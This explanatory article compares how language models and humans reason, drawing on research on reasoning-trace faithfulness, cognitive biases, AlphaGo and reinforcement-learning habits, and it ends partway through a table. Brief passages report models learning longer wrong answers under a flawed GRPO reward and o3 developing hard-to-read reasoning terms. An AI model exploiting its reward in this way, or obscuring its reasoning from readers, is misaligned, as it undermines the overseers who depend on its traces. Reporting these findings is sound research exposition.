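# Do neural networks trained on human data reason like humans, and does that make them predictable?

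## What would it mean for a language model to reason like a person?

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models, which are neural networks that learn to predict text, most of it written by people. When a recent model is given a hard problem, it usually writes out its reasoning before it answers, and this reads much like a person thinking aloud, with false starts, doubts and changes of plan. If models do reason as people do, some of what security staff have learned from long experience with human attackers and human mistakes might also apply to models.

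Researchers disagree about how closely language models reason like people. In the July 2026 Quanta Magazine essay *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI says that "the model is reasoning like a human would", while Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University likens the reasoning that models write out to mumbling. The disagreement is partly about facts, but it also arises because the phrase "reason like a person" can mean several things.

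### What a language model does

A model handles text as a series of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, give the example of "unhappiness", which a common method splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". Given some text, the model computes a probability for every token that might come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A setting called temperature controls how random this choice is. At zero, the software always picks the most likely token, and at higher settings it picks less likely tokens more often. Partly because of this randomness, the same question can get different answers on different runs.

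Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The network processes an immense amount of text, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of the network's internal connections whenever it predicts the text wrongly. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 experts, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Nobody programs in the rules of grammar or arithmetic, so the network learns whatever helps it predict the text.

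Reinforcement learning usually comes after pretraining. The model makes its own attempts at a task, and the training procedure strengthens whatever led to the attempts that earned a reward, for instance by ending in the correct answer to a maths problem. Pretraining pushes a model towards what people wrote, but reinforcement learning can strengthen any method that gets results, including one that no person would use.

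A reasoning model is a language model that developers have trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to write at length before it answers. This text is called its reasoning trace, or chain of thought. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes a riddle about something dark that lives up high until someone grinds it and stays dry until someone drowns it. A model without reasoning answered "sugar cube" at once, then justified the answer line by line. A reasoning model went through the clues, considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and settled on the coffee bean.

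An agent is a language model that acts over many steps through tools such as a command line or a web browser. It issues a command, receives the result as text and issues the next command based on that result.

### Answers, written steps and internal computation

One person adds 48 and 37 by columns, adding 8 and 7 to get 15, writing 5 and carrying 1, then adding 4, 3 and 1 to get 8. Another rounds 48 up to 50, adds 37 to get 87, and subtracts the extra 2. Both get 85, so a teacher who sees only the answers can't tell which method each person used. Both methods are ordinary. *Non-adaptive strategy selection in adults with high mathematical anxiety* sorts adults' mental addition into ten strategies, of which working by columns was the most frequent. *Decade effects in mental addition* notes that people often split an addition that crosses a ten into two parts.

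Now suppose a language model writes out the column method, including the carry. Its written steps match the column adder's, but the network may have reached 85 internally without carrying. It may have written those steps because they usually accompany a sum in text.

A language model could resemble a person in its answers and errors, in its written steps, or in its internal computation, and evidence for one of these is not automatically evidence for another. Shared wrong answers are better evidence of a shared method than shared right answers. If the correct answer to an addition problem is 85, any sound method will produce it, so two solvers agreeing on 85 shows very little about whether they used the same method. If both answer 75, they probably both forgot to carry the ten.

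*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies a scheme long used in cognitive science to language models. The neuroscientist David Marr proposed it in 1982 for any system that processes information, and it has three levels. The computational level is the problem the system solves and what an ideal solution would look like. The algorithmic level is the procedure and representations the system uses. The implementation level is their physical form, in brain cells or in the units and connections of a network. The steps a model writes out are output rather than one of these levels, and at best they are evidence about its algorithm.

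The value of that evidence depends on faithfulness, the degree to which a reasoning trace reflects what actually produced the answer. Faithfulness is hard to test directly, but in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) tested something close to it, whether the written steps form a valid derivation. They trained small networks from scratch on artificial school arithmetic problems in which a program can check every step, and they trained the main model only on valid working. On problems like those in training, correct answers and valid working nearly always went together. The hardest test problems needed 23 operations, while the training problems needed at most 15. On these hardest problems, the model got 58% of answers right, but 31.6% of those right answers came with invalid working. More than half of the invalid traces had no errors of form or arithmetic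 but used the wrong quantity in some step, which a casual reader would easily miss.

In a second experiment, the researchers trained other networks on worked steps taken from unrelated problems. These networks never produced a valid trace, yet they correctly answered 82% of problems of familiar lengths, including nearly all the very short ones. At fifteen operations, they answered only about a fifth correctly.

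These were tiny networks trained on a made-up task, and Puduppully and colleagues say that they did not measure the internal computation. The experiment therefore cannot show whether a network that wrote an invalid trace did useful reasoning internally, or whether one that wrote a valid trace followed it. Bubeck thinks that critical results on older models are weak evidence about current ones, and the critics whom Quanta Magazine interviewed grant that findings on small models may not generalise. Still, the experiment shows that a network can give the right answer beside steps that do not lead to it, even after training on perfect examples and with no incentive to conceal anything.

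### How psychologists study reasoning in people

Psychologists can't observe thoughts directly either, so one approach is to study people's answers, especially wrong ones. Suppose a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? The answer is 5 cents, because if the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. *Conflict Detection and Logical Complexity* reports that a vast majority of educated university students give the intuitive answer, 10 cents. This mistake is an example of a cognitive bias, a systematic departure from sound judgement. Another is the content effect, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its subject matter is believable when only its logic should count.

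Tests of bias show what mistakes people make, but not the reasoning that led to them. To study that reasoning, psychologists ask people to say whatever comes to mind while solving a problem, and then study the transcript. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon used this think-aloud method in the early days of cognitive science to build computer models of human problem solving. It fell out of favour because analysing transcripts by hand takes so long that most studies had only a handful of participants.

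Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, used language models to analyze the transcripts, which let them study 640 people. Participants played the Game of 24, in which a player must combine four numbers by basic arithmetic to make 24. Given 4, 7, 8 and 8, for example, one solution is (7 − 8 ÷ 8) × 4. The transcripts showed something that scores alone would not, which is that on problems only division could solve, 47% of the people who failed had never tried dividing.

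Thinking aloud might change how people think. Wurgaft and colleagues compared their talkers with 60 people who were not asked to speak. The talkers took longer, averaging 125 seconds against 118, and solved 49% of problems against 53%, a gap in accuracy that fell just short of statistical significance. The same problems were hard for both groups, which suggests that talking slowed people down without changing how they reasoned. The method could still miss part of their reasoning, because people may not say everything they consider.

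Think-aloud records are the natural human counterpart to a model's reasoning trace, and *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (2025) compares 1,346 of them with model traces. A person can usually solve the problem silently, and speaking aloud reports the thinking as it happens. A model's trace, however, becomes input for every later token, so it can affect the answer whether or not it describes how the model reached it.

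### Three meanings of "leap"

People who read reasoning traces often remark on sudden leaps in them, and the word covers at least three things.

A leap may be a skipped step, where the trace goes from the question to a result with nothing in between, as when someone writes "48 + 37 = 85" without mentioning the carry. Human transcripts have the same gaps. The solver may have done the missing step without writing it down, or may never have needed it, and a reader can't tell which from the text alone.

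A leap may also be a shift from one approach to another within the trace. The reasoning model's move from pencils to coffee beans was a small shift. Shifts are at least visible, and researchers count them with fairly crude methods. *Large Reasoning Models are not thinking straight* (2025), for example, splits traces into separate thoughts wherever "Wait" or "Alternatively" appears. This can miscount shifts, because a model may write "Wait" and continue with the same approach, or change approach without using any such word.

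Insight, a stronger notion, is a sudden change in understanding that makes a problem solvable. Chandolia, Kidd and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Aha! Moments in Problem Solving and Generative Ideation*, describe it as a process that typically follows an impasse, which the solver escapes by restructuring the problem. They distinguish insight from the aha! moment, the feeling of suddenness, confidence and delight that tends to come with it. People sometimes have this feeling about wrong answers, so it doesn't prove that insight has occurred.

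In a typical insight problem, people look for one word that goes with SLEEPING, BEAN and TRASH. Most try a few associations, get stuck, and then suddenly think of BAG. To measure this suddenness, psychologists ask solvers to rate at intervals how "warm" (close to a solution) they feel. In algebra problems, the ratings rise steadily. In classic insight problems, they stay low until just before the end and then jump, although Moroshkina, Pavliuchik and colleagues (2024), in *The Aha! experience is associated with a drop in the perceived difficulty*, note that some later studies had mixed results.

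Researchers disagree about why insight feels sudden. On one account, the mind works on the problem unconsciously and only the result becomes conscious. On the other, the search is conscious throughout, but the solver has a mistaken picture of the problem; once a better picture replaces it, the answer is only a step or two away and comes faster than expected. This matters for comparing people with models because, on the first account, even a completely honest transcript of a person's thinking would omit the decisive steps. Chandolia and colleagues cite some evidence of such a gap, from think-aloud studies in which people stopped talking before an insight and were worse at solving problems by insight when they had to talk. Think-aloud records therefore have the least detail at the point where comparing them with a model's trace would be most useful.

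### Resemblance is not predictability

Predicting a system means saying in advance what it will do. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes prediction in terms of measurable outcomes, such as performance and safety, at scales ranging from a single query to the state of the whole field years ahead. The choice of outcome matters. A company that gives an agent access to its files may not care how the agent words its notes, but it would like to know whether the agent will delete anything.

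A failure can be predictable too, as *Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues* (2022) points out. For example, some children learning subtraction always take the smaller digit from the larger in each column and never borrow, so they work out 52 − 38 as 26. *Are Agents Ready to Teach?* (2026) includes an exercise with eight answers from such a learner. The faulty rule reproduces all eight, including two that are correct because those sums need no borrowing. A teacher who has found the rule can predict each of the learner's next answers, while one who thinks the learner is merely careless cannot tell which will be wrong. John Seely Brown and Richard Burton developed this way of analysing errors in the 1970s, and *MalruleLib* (2026) credits them with using it to predict mistakes pupils had not yet made.

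That learner is human and easy to predict, but much human behaviour is less tidy and less stable. *Enriching Psychological Research by Exploring the Source and Nature of Noise* (Sundh, Millroth and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that people faced with similar choices do not choose the same way each time, and that this inconsistency typically limits the quality of human judgement more than bias does. In one well-known pattern, people choose each option in proportion to how often it is rewarded. If someone picks the left-hand lever 70% of the time for this reason, an observer who knows only that percentage will still be wrong about three presses in ten. A model that copied human reasoning perfectly, including the noise, would be just as hard to predict. Temperature can add further variation, and researchers can measure how much of a model's error comes from inconsistency between runs.

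Conversely, a system can be very unlike a person and still be easy to predict, as a pocket calculator is. GPT-4, now an old model, provides a less obvious example. Ku and colleagues describe tests in which it had to count the letters in a list. It succeeded 97% of the time when the right answer was 30, but only 17% of the time when the right answer was 29. No person who can count to 30 has this kind of trouble with 29. Researchers had predicted this kind of failure from the training objective alone. They reasoned that a network trained to predict text should do better when the correct output is common in writing, and 30 appears more often than 29.

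That success does not mean that alien models are predictable in general. Keller and Eisenmann observe that people understand these models' hardware, software and training objective very well, yet still fail to foresee many of their abilities.

When a model resembles people, how much that helps us predict its answers depends on what exactly they share. The column adder and the rounder agree on 48 + 37 and will agree on most sums like it, so we can predict one's answers from the other's as long as both are correct. If they slip under time pressure, the column adder is likely to forget the carry and say 75, while the rounder is likely to forget to subtract the extra 2 and say 87. Someone who had seen only their correct answers could not tell which mistake to expect from whom.

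## Why might training on human text produce human-like reasoning?

The main reason to expect human-like reasoning from a language model is that it learns by predicting what people wrote. For example, a pupil who never borrows, and instead subtracts the smaller digit from the larger in each column, works out 52 − 38 as 26. To predict all of this pupil's answers, a network would have to learn the faulty rule, or something equivalent to it, rather than subtract correctly.

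### From predicting words to modelling thought

The same reasoning applies to text in general. A network can predict many words from grammar and common phrases alone. Its remaining errors tend to occur where the next word depends on something the writer worked out, such as the total of a bill or the culprit in a detective story. To reduce those errors, the network has to compute something that gives the same result as the writer's thinking. Since the writers had human methods and human weaknesses, the network should end up with some of both. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) repeats a remark by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, that text is a "shadow" of whatever caused it, so a network that learns to predict text is also learning to predict its cause.

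The last step is the weak point, because a network and a person could get the same results by different methods, as when one person adds column by column and another rounds first.

Jake Russin, a postdoctoral researcher at Brown University, says in The Brown Daily Herald's *LLM reasoning has striking similarities with human cognition, Brown researchers find* that training on human language gives models an implicit incentive to mimic human cognitive processes. In his view, this makes it hard to tell whether a model that behaves like a person shares some fundamental principle with people or has merely learned to imitate them.

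Russin was commenting on an experiment by colleagues in which people and models had to work out the meaning of a made-up adjective. Participants saw shapes of various sizes and colours, guessed which ones the adjective described, and learned whether each guess was right. The adjective might mean "blue", for example, or "blue or a triangle". Roman Feiman, one of the researchers, says that language models were closer to people than other computational models were, in both their right and wrong answers. David Badre, who chairs the university's department of cognitive and psychological sciences and took no part in the study, thinks this suggests similar underlying computations. But Feiman acknowledges that it is difficult to rule out something similar in a model's training data, in which case imitation would explain the match just as well.

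Which explanation is right matters for predicting what a model will do. If a model resembles people because it imitates them, the resemblance should be strongest on tasks that people have written about at length, and it may vanish on a task that nobody has described. Principles of reasoning that models and people share would still apply to such a task. For example, perhaps any efficient learner tries simple rules before complicated ones, in which case a model should do so on an unfamiliar task too.

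### Predicting people is not the same as being one

Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, agrees that predicting text means modelling whatever produced it, but he doesn't expect the resulting model to think like a person. He imagines an actress who knows someone well enough to play them, including the mistakes they would make. She has to predict those mistakes, but she need not be prone to them herself.

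Some text is also much harder to predict than to write. Anyone can multiply 89 by 97 and write "8,633 = 89 × 97", but a predictor that has seen only "8,633 =" has to find the factors, and no known practical method can do this for large enough primes. Scientists write down what an experiment found, while a model predicting their paper has to foresee the result. People also spend days polishing text that a model must predict with a fixed amount of computation for each token. Yudkowsky concludes that it would be surprising if models ended up thinking the way people do, because predicting human text is a different task from being human and a harder one.

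Several replies in the discussion of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* dispute that conclusion. One commenter points out that human brains also work partly by predicting what the senses will report, so prediction alone does not set models apart. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* makes much the same point, that an AI predicts the next token at the level where a person predicts the next sensation. This removes one reason to expect models and people to reason differently, but it gives little reason to expect them to reason alike. Brains and networks predict different things, have different structures and work under different limits, and the commenter thinks any differences in thinking come from these factors.

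Another objection is that we can infer little about what an imperfect network does from what perfect prediction would require. No model comes close to factoring every number on the internet, and a model may make most of its progress on ordinary prose. In the discussion, Yudkowsky explains that he was answering people who thought a model trained on human text could never become more capable than the humans who wrote it. His examples are good evidence against that view, but weaker evidence that models will think differently from humans, since a network could outdo the writers by using their methods with fewer mistakes.

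A commenter who works in biology argues that the imitation picture is useful in practice. It predicts that a model will probably struggle to write code for an unusual variant of an algorithm, because little on the internet resembles it. The commenter argues that thinking of the model as a token predictor gives no prediction at all. Models have become far better at programming since 2023, so the prediction about code is now much less reliable. A rule of thumb based on the contents of the training text needs revising whenever the training changes.

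Imitation may also break down as a model writes. One commenter describes Yann LeCun's argument that a model treats its own earlier output as though a person had written it. For example, it might write in a chess analysis that the queen is gone when the queen is still on the board. Chess books don't contain this mistake, so they offer no example of how to continue after it, and the analysis drifts further from anything a person would write. Another commenter replies that people also make such mistakes, then notice and fix them, and that ChatGPT can do the same. How often a model corrects itself depends partly on whether its training data included examples of people or other models correcting their own mistakes.

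### What pretraining supplies

*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) examines which documents a model draws on when it reasons, whereas the arguments above all start from the training task. Measuring a document's influence exactly would require retraining the model without it and comparing the two versions, which is far too expensive. The researchers instead used a mathematical approximation to estimate how the probability of a given answer would change if one document counted slightly more in training. They applied it to two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters (adjustable connection strengths), and to a sample of 5 million pretraining documents.

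Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 simple mathematical ones, such as (7 − 4) × 7 or the slope of a line. The answer to a factual question appeared among the 500 most influential documents in 55% of cases for the smaller model and 30% for the larger one. The answer to a mathematical question almost never appeared there, even when it was present elsewhere in the sample. A document that influenced one slope question tended to influence other slope questions with different numbers, and many of the most influential documents showed how to do that kind of problem, using a formula or code.

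So the models had learned methods from text, as the imitation argument predicts, rather than looking up answers. But computer code was heavily overrepresented among the influential documents, and a formula or program contains only the finished method, without the false starts of whoever worked it out. A model that learns to calculate slopes from code uses the same formula as people, which is a much weaker similarity than thinking the way they do. The experiment also covered only easy mathematics and did not include reasoning models.

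Models may be able to learn some of the groundwork for reasoning without human writing. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) reports that models learn language, code and mathematics better if they first train on abstract, structured data. The paper compares this to infants stacking blocks before they move on to sophisticated reasoning. If such data helps build an ability, imitation of human authors doesn't fully explain that ability.

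Biases are a better test of human-like reasoning than correct methods, because no sensible method would produce them. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) asked whether a model's biases come from pretraining or from fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. They measured 32 biases by giving a model two versions of a question. In a test of anchoring, where an irrelevant number influences the answer, one version asks what share of a budget to allocate, and the other first asks whether the share should exceed 74%. They converted the difference between the answers into a score from −1 to 1, where positive means that the model leaned the way people are expected to lean.

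The researchers then swapped the fine-tuning data of two models. OLMo normally learns to follow instructions from one collection of examples and T5 from another, so they trained each model on each collection three times, with different random settings. Models with the same pretraining had more similar bias scores than models with the same instruction data, the opposite of what we would expect if the biases came from the instructions. On a standard measure of grouping, where 1 means perfectly distinct groups and 0 means no grouping, sorting the models by pretraining scored 0.104 and sorting them by instruction data scored 0.028. The same pattern appeared in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had fine-tuned.

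The comparison supports pretraining as the larger source, though 0.104 is still weak grouping and individual scores varied between random settings. It does not show that the biases came from human text, because OLMo and T5 differ in both architecture and training data, and the experiment cannot separate the two. On one test of the content effect, the standard fine-tuned version of T5 scored 0.50, while that of OLMo scored −0.32, so OLMo leaned the opposite way from people. Most of the OLMo versions kept this reversed bias after the swap. These results weaken the imitation argument, because both models should have scored positive if they had simply absorbed the biases of the people who wrote their training text.

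### Habits that give reinforcement learning something to work with

Pretraining also affects how much a model gains from reinforcement learning. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) gave two small models the same reinforcement learning on Countdown, a number puzzle like the Game of 24 but with a varying target. For example, a player given 25, 30, 3 and 4 can reach a target of 32 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started with similarly low scores, but Alibaba's Qwen rose to about 60% while Meta's Llama reached only 30%.

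The researchers looked for four habits of skilled human problem solvers: checking results, backing out of a failing approach, setting subgoals, and working backwards from the target. Qwen showed all four more often than Llama before any reinforcement learning. To test whether this mattered, the researchers fine-tuned Llama on a small set of solutions that displayed the habits, then repeated the reinforcement learning. Llama then did as well as Qwen, even when every solution in the set reached a wrong answer, so the improvement didn't depend on seeing correct answers. Extra length didn't explain it either, because Llama's accuracy stayed at around 30–35% when the examples contained only meaningless filler.

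This makes sense because reinforcement learning cannot strengthen a habit that never appears in the model's attempts. Human text could supply these habits, but Gandhi and colleagues found little backtracking or checking in 200,000 documents sampled from two collections of mathematical text, probably because people rarely publish their failed attempts. When they gave Llama extra pretraining on mathematical documents selected for these habits, it again caught up with Qwen, while documents selected for lacking them brought little benefit. Another model had rewritten all these documents as a question, some thinking and an answer, so the data was not purely human.

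Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, found some reflective habits in base models, which have had only pretraining. They gave 500 mathematics problems to several base models, including the one DeepSeek, a Chinese company, used to make R1-Zero. R1-Zero is a reasoning model known for an apparent "aha moment" during reinforcement learning, but its base model already wrote things like "Aha!" and "Let's check if we made an error". In one answer about Pascal's triangle, it wrote "awkward silence", then "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." Since there was no silence to describe, the phrase almost certainly comes from how people write. This shows that a model can learn to sound like a person having second thoughts, whether or not it also learns to reconsider.

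A pretrained model can also be capable of self-reflection but rarely show it. *From Emergence to Control* (2025) found that a small pretrained Qwen model sometimes produced self-reflection, though far less often than a version fine-tuned on a reasoning model's output. Yet the pretrained model's internal activity already differed between reflective and unreflective passages.

### Go, with and without human games

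Language models are trained on human text, so researchers can't easily see what they would be like without it. The board game Go, in which two players take turns placing stones on a grid to surround territory, allows such a comparison. DeepMind built some programs that learned Go with human examples and others that learned without them.

AlphaGo first learned from human games. Silver (2016) describes training a network on 30 million positions from an online Go server to predict the human player's move. On positions it had not seen, its first choice matched the human move 57% of the time. AlphaGo then improved by playing against versions of itself, and in March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, four games to one.

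In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained AlphaGo Zero without any human games. They gave it the rules, and it learned by playing against itself, starting from random moves. After three days of training, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. That version had an older design, so not all of the margin came from training without human data. AlphaGo Master is a closer comparison because it used the same learning algorithm and type of network, but began from human games and had some hand-built features. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat it by 89 games to 11.

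Silver and colleagues trained a network of the same design as AlphaGo Zero's on human games. This network predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day of starting to train. The researchers suggest that AlphaGo Zero may have learned a strategy "qualitatively different to human play".

Even so, AlphaGo Zero resembled people in some ways. Three hours into training, it focused greedily on capturing stones, much as a human beginner does. It later discovered several standard corner sequences that professionals use, but eventually played previously unknown variations more often. It was slow to learn ladders, a kind of chase across the board, whereas people learn them in their first lessons. Imitation can't explain the similarities, because the program never saw a human game. They must come from the game itself, which rewards certain ways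 of playing whoever the player is. Russin finds this kind of shared principle hard to tell apart from imitation in language models.

The best-known example of unhuman play came from the original AlphaGo. In the second game against Lee, its 37th move surprised experts, and AlphaGo's own estimate of the chance that a human would play there was about one in ten thousand. AlphaGo could choose the move anyway because that estimate only guided its search. Silver and colleagues describe how AlphaGo Zero's search works, in a form almost identical to that of an earlier AlphaGo. At each point in the search, the program explores the move with the highest value of

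Q + c × P × √N ÷ (1 + n)

Here Q is the average result the search has found for the move, P is the probability the network assigned to the move before the search, N is the number of times the search has tried any move from that position, n is the number of times it has tried this one, and c is a constant. If P is 0.3 for an ordinary move and 0.0001 for an odd one, the ordinary move starts with a bonus 3,000 times as large. But each time the search tries a move, n rises and that move's bonus shrinks, so the search can eventually try the odd move. If that leads to good results, the move's Q can outweigh its low P. Bailey, in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, infers that this is what happened, since a move so unlikely for a human must have had a very high value to be chosen.

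Move 37 therefore shows that a program can start from human games and still depart from human practice when it learns and searches for winning moves. It does not show what happens without human data. Fan Hui, the European champion whom AlphaGo had beaten earlier, told Google Arts & Culture that AlphaGo's decisions were free of human tradition and teaching, but that describes AlphaGo Zero better than the program that played move 37. People can play such unlikely moves too. *AlphaGo*, Google DeepMind's own account of the project, gives the same odds of one in ten thousand for Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, which helped him win.

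The move also illustrates Yudkowsky's actress analogy, because AlphaGo could estimate what people would do and then do something else. An observer who knew only that AlphaGo played to win could have predicted the result of the match but not the move.

### What reinforcement learning and machine-written traces change

Language models are more like AlphaGo than AlphaGo Zero, because their reinforcement learning normally starts from a network already trained on a great deal of human text. This is true even of R1-Zero. The "Zero" means that DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to the pretrained model, without first fine-tuning it on worked examples.

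Reinforcement learning starts from human habits and keeps those that increase reward. When Gandhi and colleagues taught Llama four habits together, the later training strengthened checking and backtracking, while setting subgoals and working backwards faded. Qwen at first wrote comments such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high", but later it tried one combination after another without comment until one worked. It may still have checked each result internally, but its written reasoning became less like a person thinking aloud as its score rose.

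Training can also make reasoning longer without making it more careful. Liu and colleagues found a flaw in GRPO, a popular reinforcement learning method that divides the penalty for a wrong answer by the answer's length. A wrong answer of 1,000 tokens gets a tenth of the penalty per token that a wrong answer of 100 tokens gets, so the model learns to write longer wrong answers. When the researchers removed this flaw, wrong answers stopped getting steadily longer. They also found that R1-Zero reflected on its work more often than its base model did, but that answers containing reflection were not necessarily more accurate.

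*Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of where such habits come from. It traced the word "wait", which reasoning models often write before reconsidering a step, through 120 versions of openly available models. In 18 cases, developers had applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model that hardly used the word. Accuracy on a set of mathematics problems typically rose by about 43 percentage points, but "wait" stayed almost absent in 17 of the 18 cases. One model's accuracy rose from 10.8% to 91.4%, yet it wrote the word only four times in more than two million tokens.

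The word "wait" came from training data. OLMo-3, whose developers release its intermediate versions, rarely wrote "wait" after the main part of pretraining, but wrote it about four times per thousand tokens after the next stage, when the developers added reasoning traces to the data. Of 14 models that started without the word and then trained on traces, 13 began using it. The exception tended to open sentences with "but" and "perhaps".

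Kou and colleagues tracked only this one word. Liu and colleagues counted a wider range of expressions, which may be why they saw reflection in nearly all the base models they tested.

The imitation argument also applies when a model trains on traces written by another model. The new model is trained to predict the older one's text, including its turns of phrase, so it can pick up human-sounding language secondhand. Two models that both write "wait" may have learned it from the same model and have little else in common. A model can also lose a borrowed habit without harm. Kou and colleagues taught a small Qwen model to open sentences with "Wait" and then trained it with a reinforcement learning method they had designed. The word disappeared, and accuracy rose from 41% to 78%.

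In other cases, reinforcement learning made "wait" more common. One version of OLMo-3 went from using it about five times per thousand tokens to about twelve, and increasingly wrote it without a comma or several times in a row. To test whether the word still signalled a problem, Kou and colleagues gave the model partly finished solutions, some with a deliberate arithmetic error. Before reinforcement learning, "wait" soon followed 47% of the solutions with an error and 20% of those without. Afterwards, the figures were 74% and 25%, so the word had become a better sign of a mistake. But anyone who reads "wait" as doubt, as they would in a person, still needs to know how often that model writes it when nothing is wrong.

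Evidence about these habits depends on how researchers count them. Gandhi and colleagues used a language model to label the habits in their traces, and Liu and colleagues partly did the same. Kou and colleagues had experts label 60 sentences from OLMo-3, and the experts found that real revisions became more common with reinforcement learning, rising from about 1% to 16%. For the same sentences, labels from one of two language models showed a fall from 26% to 13%. The sample is small, but an error like that would reverse a conclusion about whether training makes a model more reflective. The sharp rise in Llama's Countdown scores does not depend on such labels, so the evidence that the added examples helped is stronger than the evidence for any exact count of habits.

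Kou and colleagues studied reinforcement learning only on mathematics in English, with models of at most 32 billion parameters. The leading companies train much larger models on many more kinds of task, and the language of those models may drift further. A reward for correct answers does not discourage hard-to-read terms, and Kou and colleagues cite a finding that OpenAI's o3 developed such terms and used them more often as its reinforcement learning progressed.

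## Do language models make the same mistakes as people?

Language models make some of the same mistakes as people, especially when a problem's subject matter conflicts with its logic. This is what we would expect if they picked up human reasoning along with human text. But they also make mistakes that hardly any person would, and newer models no longer make some of the human mistakes that older ones did.

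### Believable conclusions

The following argument, adapted from *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022), is invalid: all students read, and some people who read write essays, so some students write essays. Many people accept it as valid, and its conclusion is true. But if the only readers who wrote essays were journalists, both premises would still hold and no student would write an essay.

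The flaw is easier to see if we replace essay-writers with professors. All students read, and some people who read are professors, so some students are professors. The logic is the same as before, but people are much less likely to accept this argument, a difference called the content effect. In one older experiment that Lampinen and colleagues cite, people accepted invalid arguments about 90% of the time when the conclusion was believable.

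The researchers wrote new problems, so that they could not have been in the models' training data, and gave them to people and to five models of that period: DeepMind's Chinchilla, three versions of Google's PaLM 2 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. On arguments like the one about essays, people and all five models were more accurate when the conclusion was both valid and believable, or neither, mainly because they tended to accept any believable conclusion. When the conclusion was unbelievable, logic had more effect on the answers of people and three of the models.

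The effect depended on difficulty. In an easier task, people and models completed sentences such as "If puddles are bigger than seas, then...", choosing whether seas were bigger or smaller than puddles. Both were highly accurate, and believability made no detectable difference to their accuracy.

The hardest task was a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with D on one side has 3 on the other. The task is to choose the cards that must be turned over to test the rule. The answer is D and 7, because a 7 with a D behind it would break the rule, and nothing behind the 3 could break it. Most people pick D, but they pick 3 more often than 7. They do much better when the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21, and the cards show a beer, a soda and the ages 25 and 16.

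Lampinen and colleagues made everyone choose exactly two cards, so a random guess had a one-in-six chance of being right. Overall, people did not do significantly better than chance. The slowest 15%, who took more than 80 seconds, beat chance, but only on realistic rules. The models were generally more accurate than people. They also did better on realistic rules, although the improvement was only marginally significant for two of the five models.

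### Matching scores and matching mistakes

Similar scores are fairly weak evidence of similar reasoning. Suppose a person and a model each get 70 out of 100 questions right. They may have missed the same 30 questions, or entirely different ones. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will both miss about nine of the same questions. Both score 70% in every case, so the scores don't show whether the person's mistakes help predict the model's.

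Lampinen and colleagues therefore also compared results problem by problem. Models were more likely to get an argument wrong if people often did, even among arguments of the same type. Models also tended to be more confident, giving one answer a much higher probability than the others, on problems that people answered quickly. Chance would rarely produce this much agreement, so it is much better evidence than a matching average that people and models use the same method. It still isn't proof, because some problems are harder for almost any solver.

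In Wason's puzzle, people tended to make the mistake of choosing the two cards that the rule mentions, D and 3. Models made this mistake less often, and were more likely than people to choose an irrelevant card, such as F. Lampinen and colleagues think that people and models may arrive at their answers differently. The evidence is not clear-cut, however, because scoring the models' answers another way made their errors look more like people's in some cases.

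### Misreading statistics as researchers do

Trained researchers often misinterpret P-values. A P-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the treatments were equally effective. By convention, a result is "statistically significant" if its P-value is below 0.05. This threshold is arbitrary, and P-values of 0.049 and 0.051 are practically the same evidence, but researchers often take the first to show that a treatment works and the second to show that it doesn't.

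McShane, Gal and Duhachek (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and dichotomania*, gave models questions that two of the three had previously put to researchers. In one, 52% of patients recovered on Drug A and 44% on Drug B, and the model had to say whether a new patient was more likely to recover on Drug A. If we start with no reason to favour either drug, the probability that A is better is 1 − p/2, where p is the P-value. This is 97.55% when p is 0.049 and 97.45% when p is 0.051, so the answer is yes in both cases. In a second question, the model had to say which drug it would advise doctors to prescribe. The table shows how many times out of 100 some of the models chose Drug A.

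| Model | More likely to recover, p = 0.049 | More likely to recover, p = 0.051 | Would prescribe, p = 0.049 | Would prescribe, p = 0.051 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 4o | 100 | 31 | 100 | 99 |
| ChatGPT 4 Turbo | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100 | 0 | 100 | 99 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100 | 0 | 100 | 7 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| o3 Mini | 100 | 0 | 100 | 18 |

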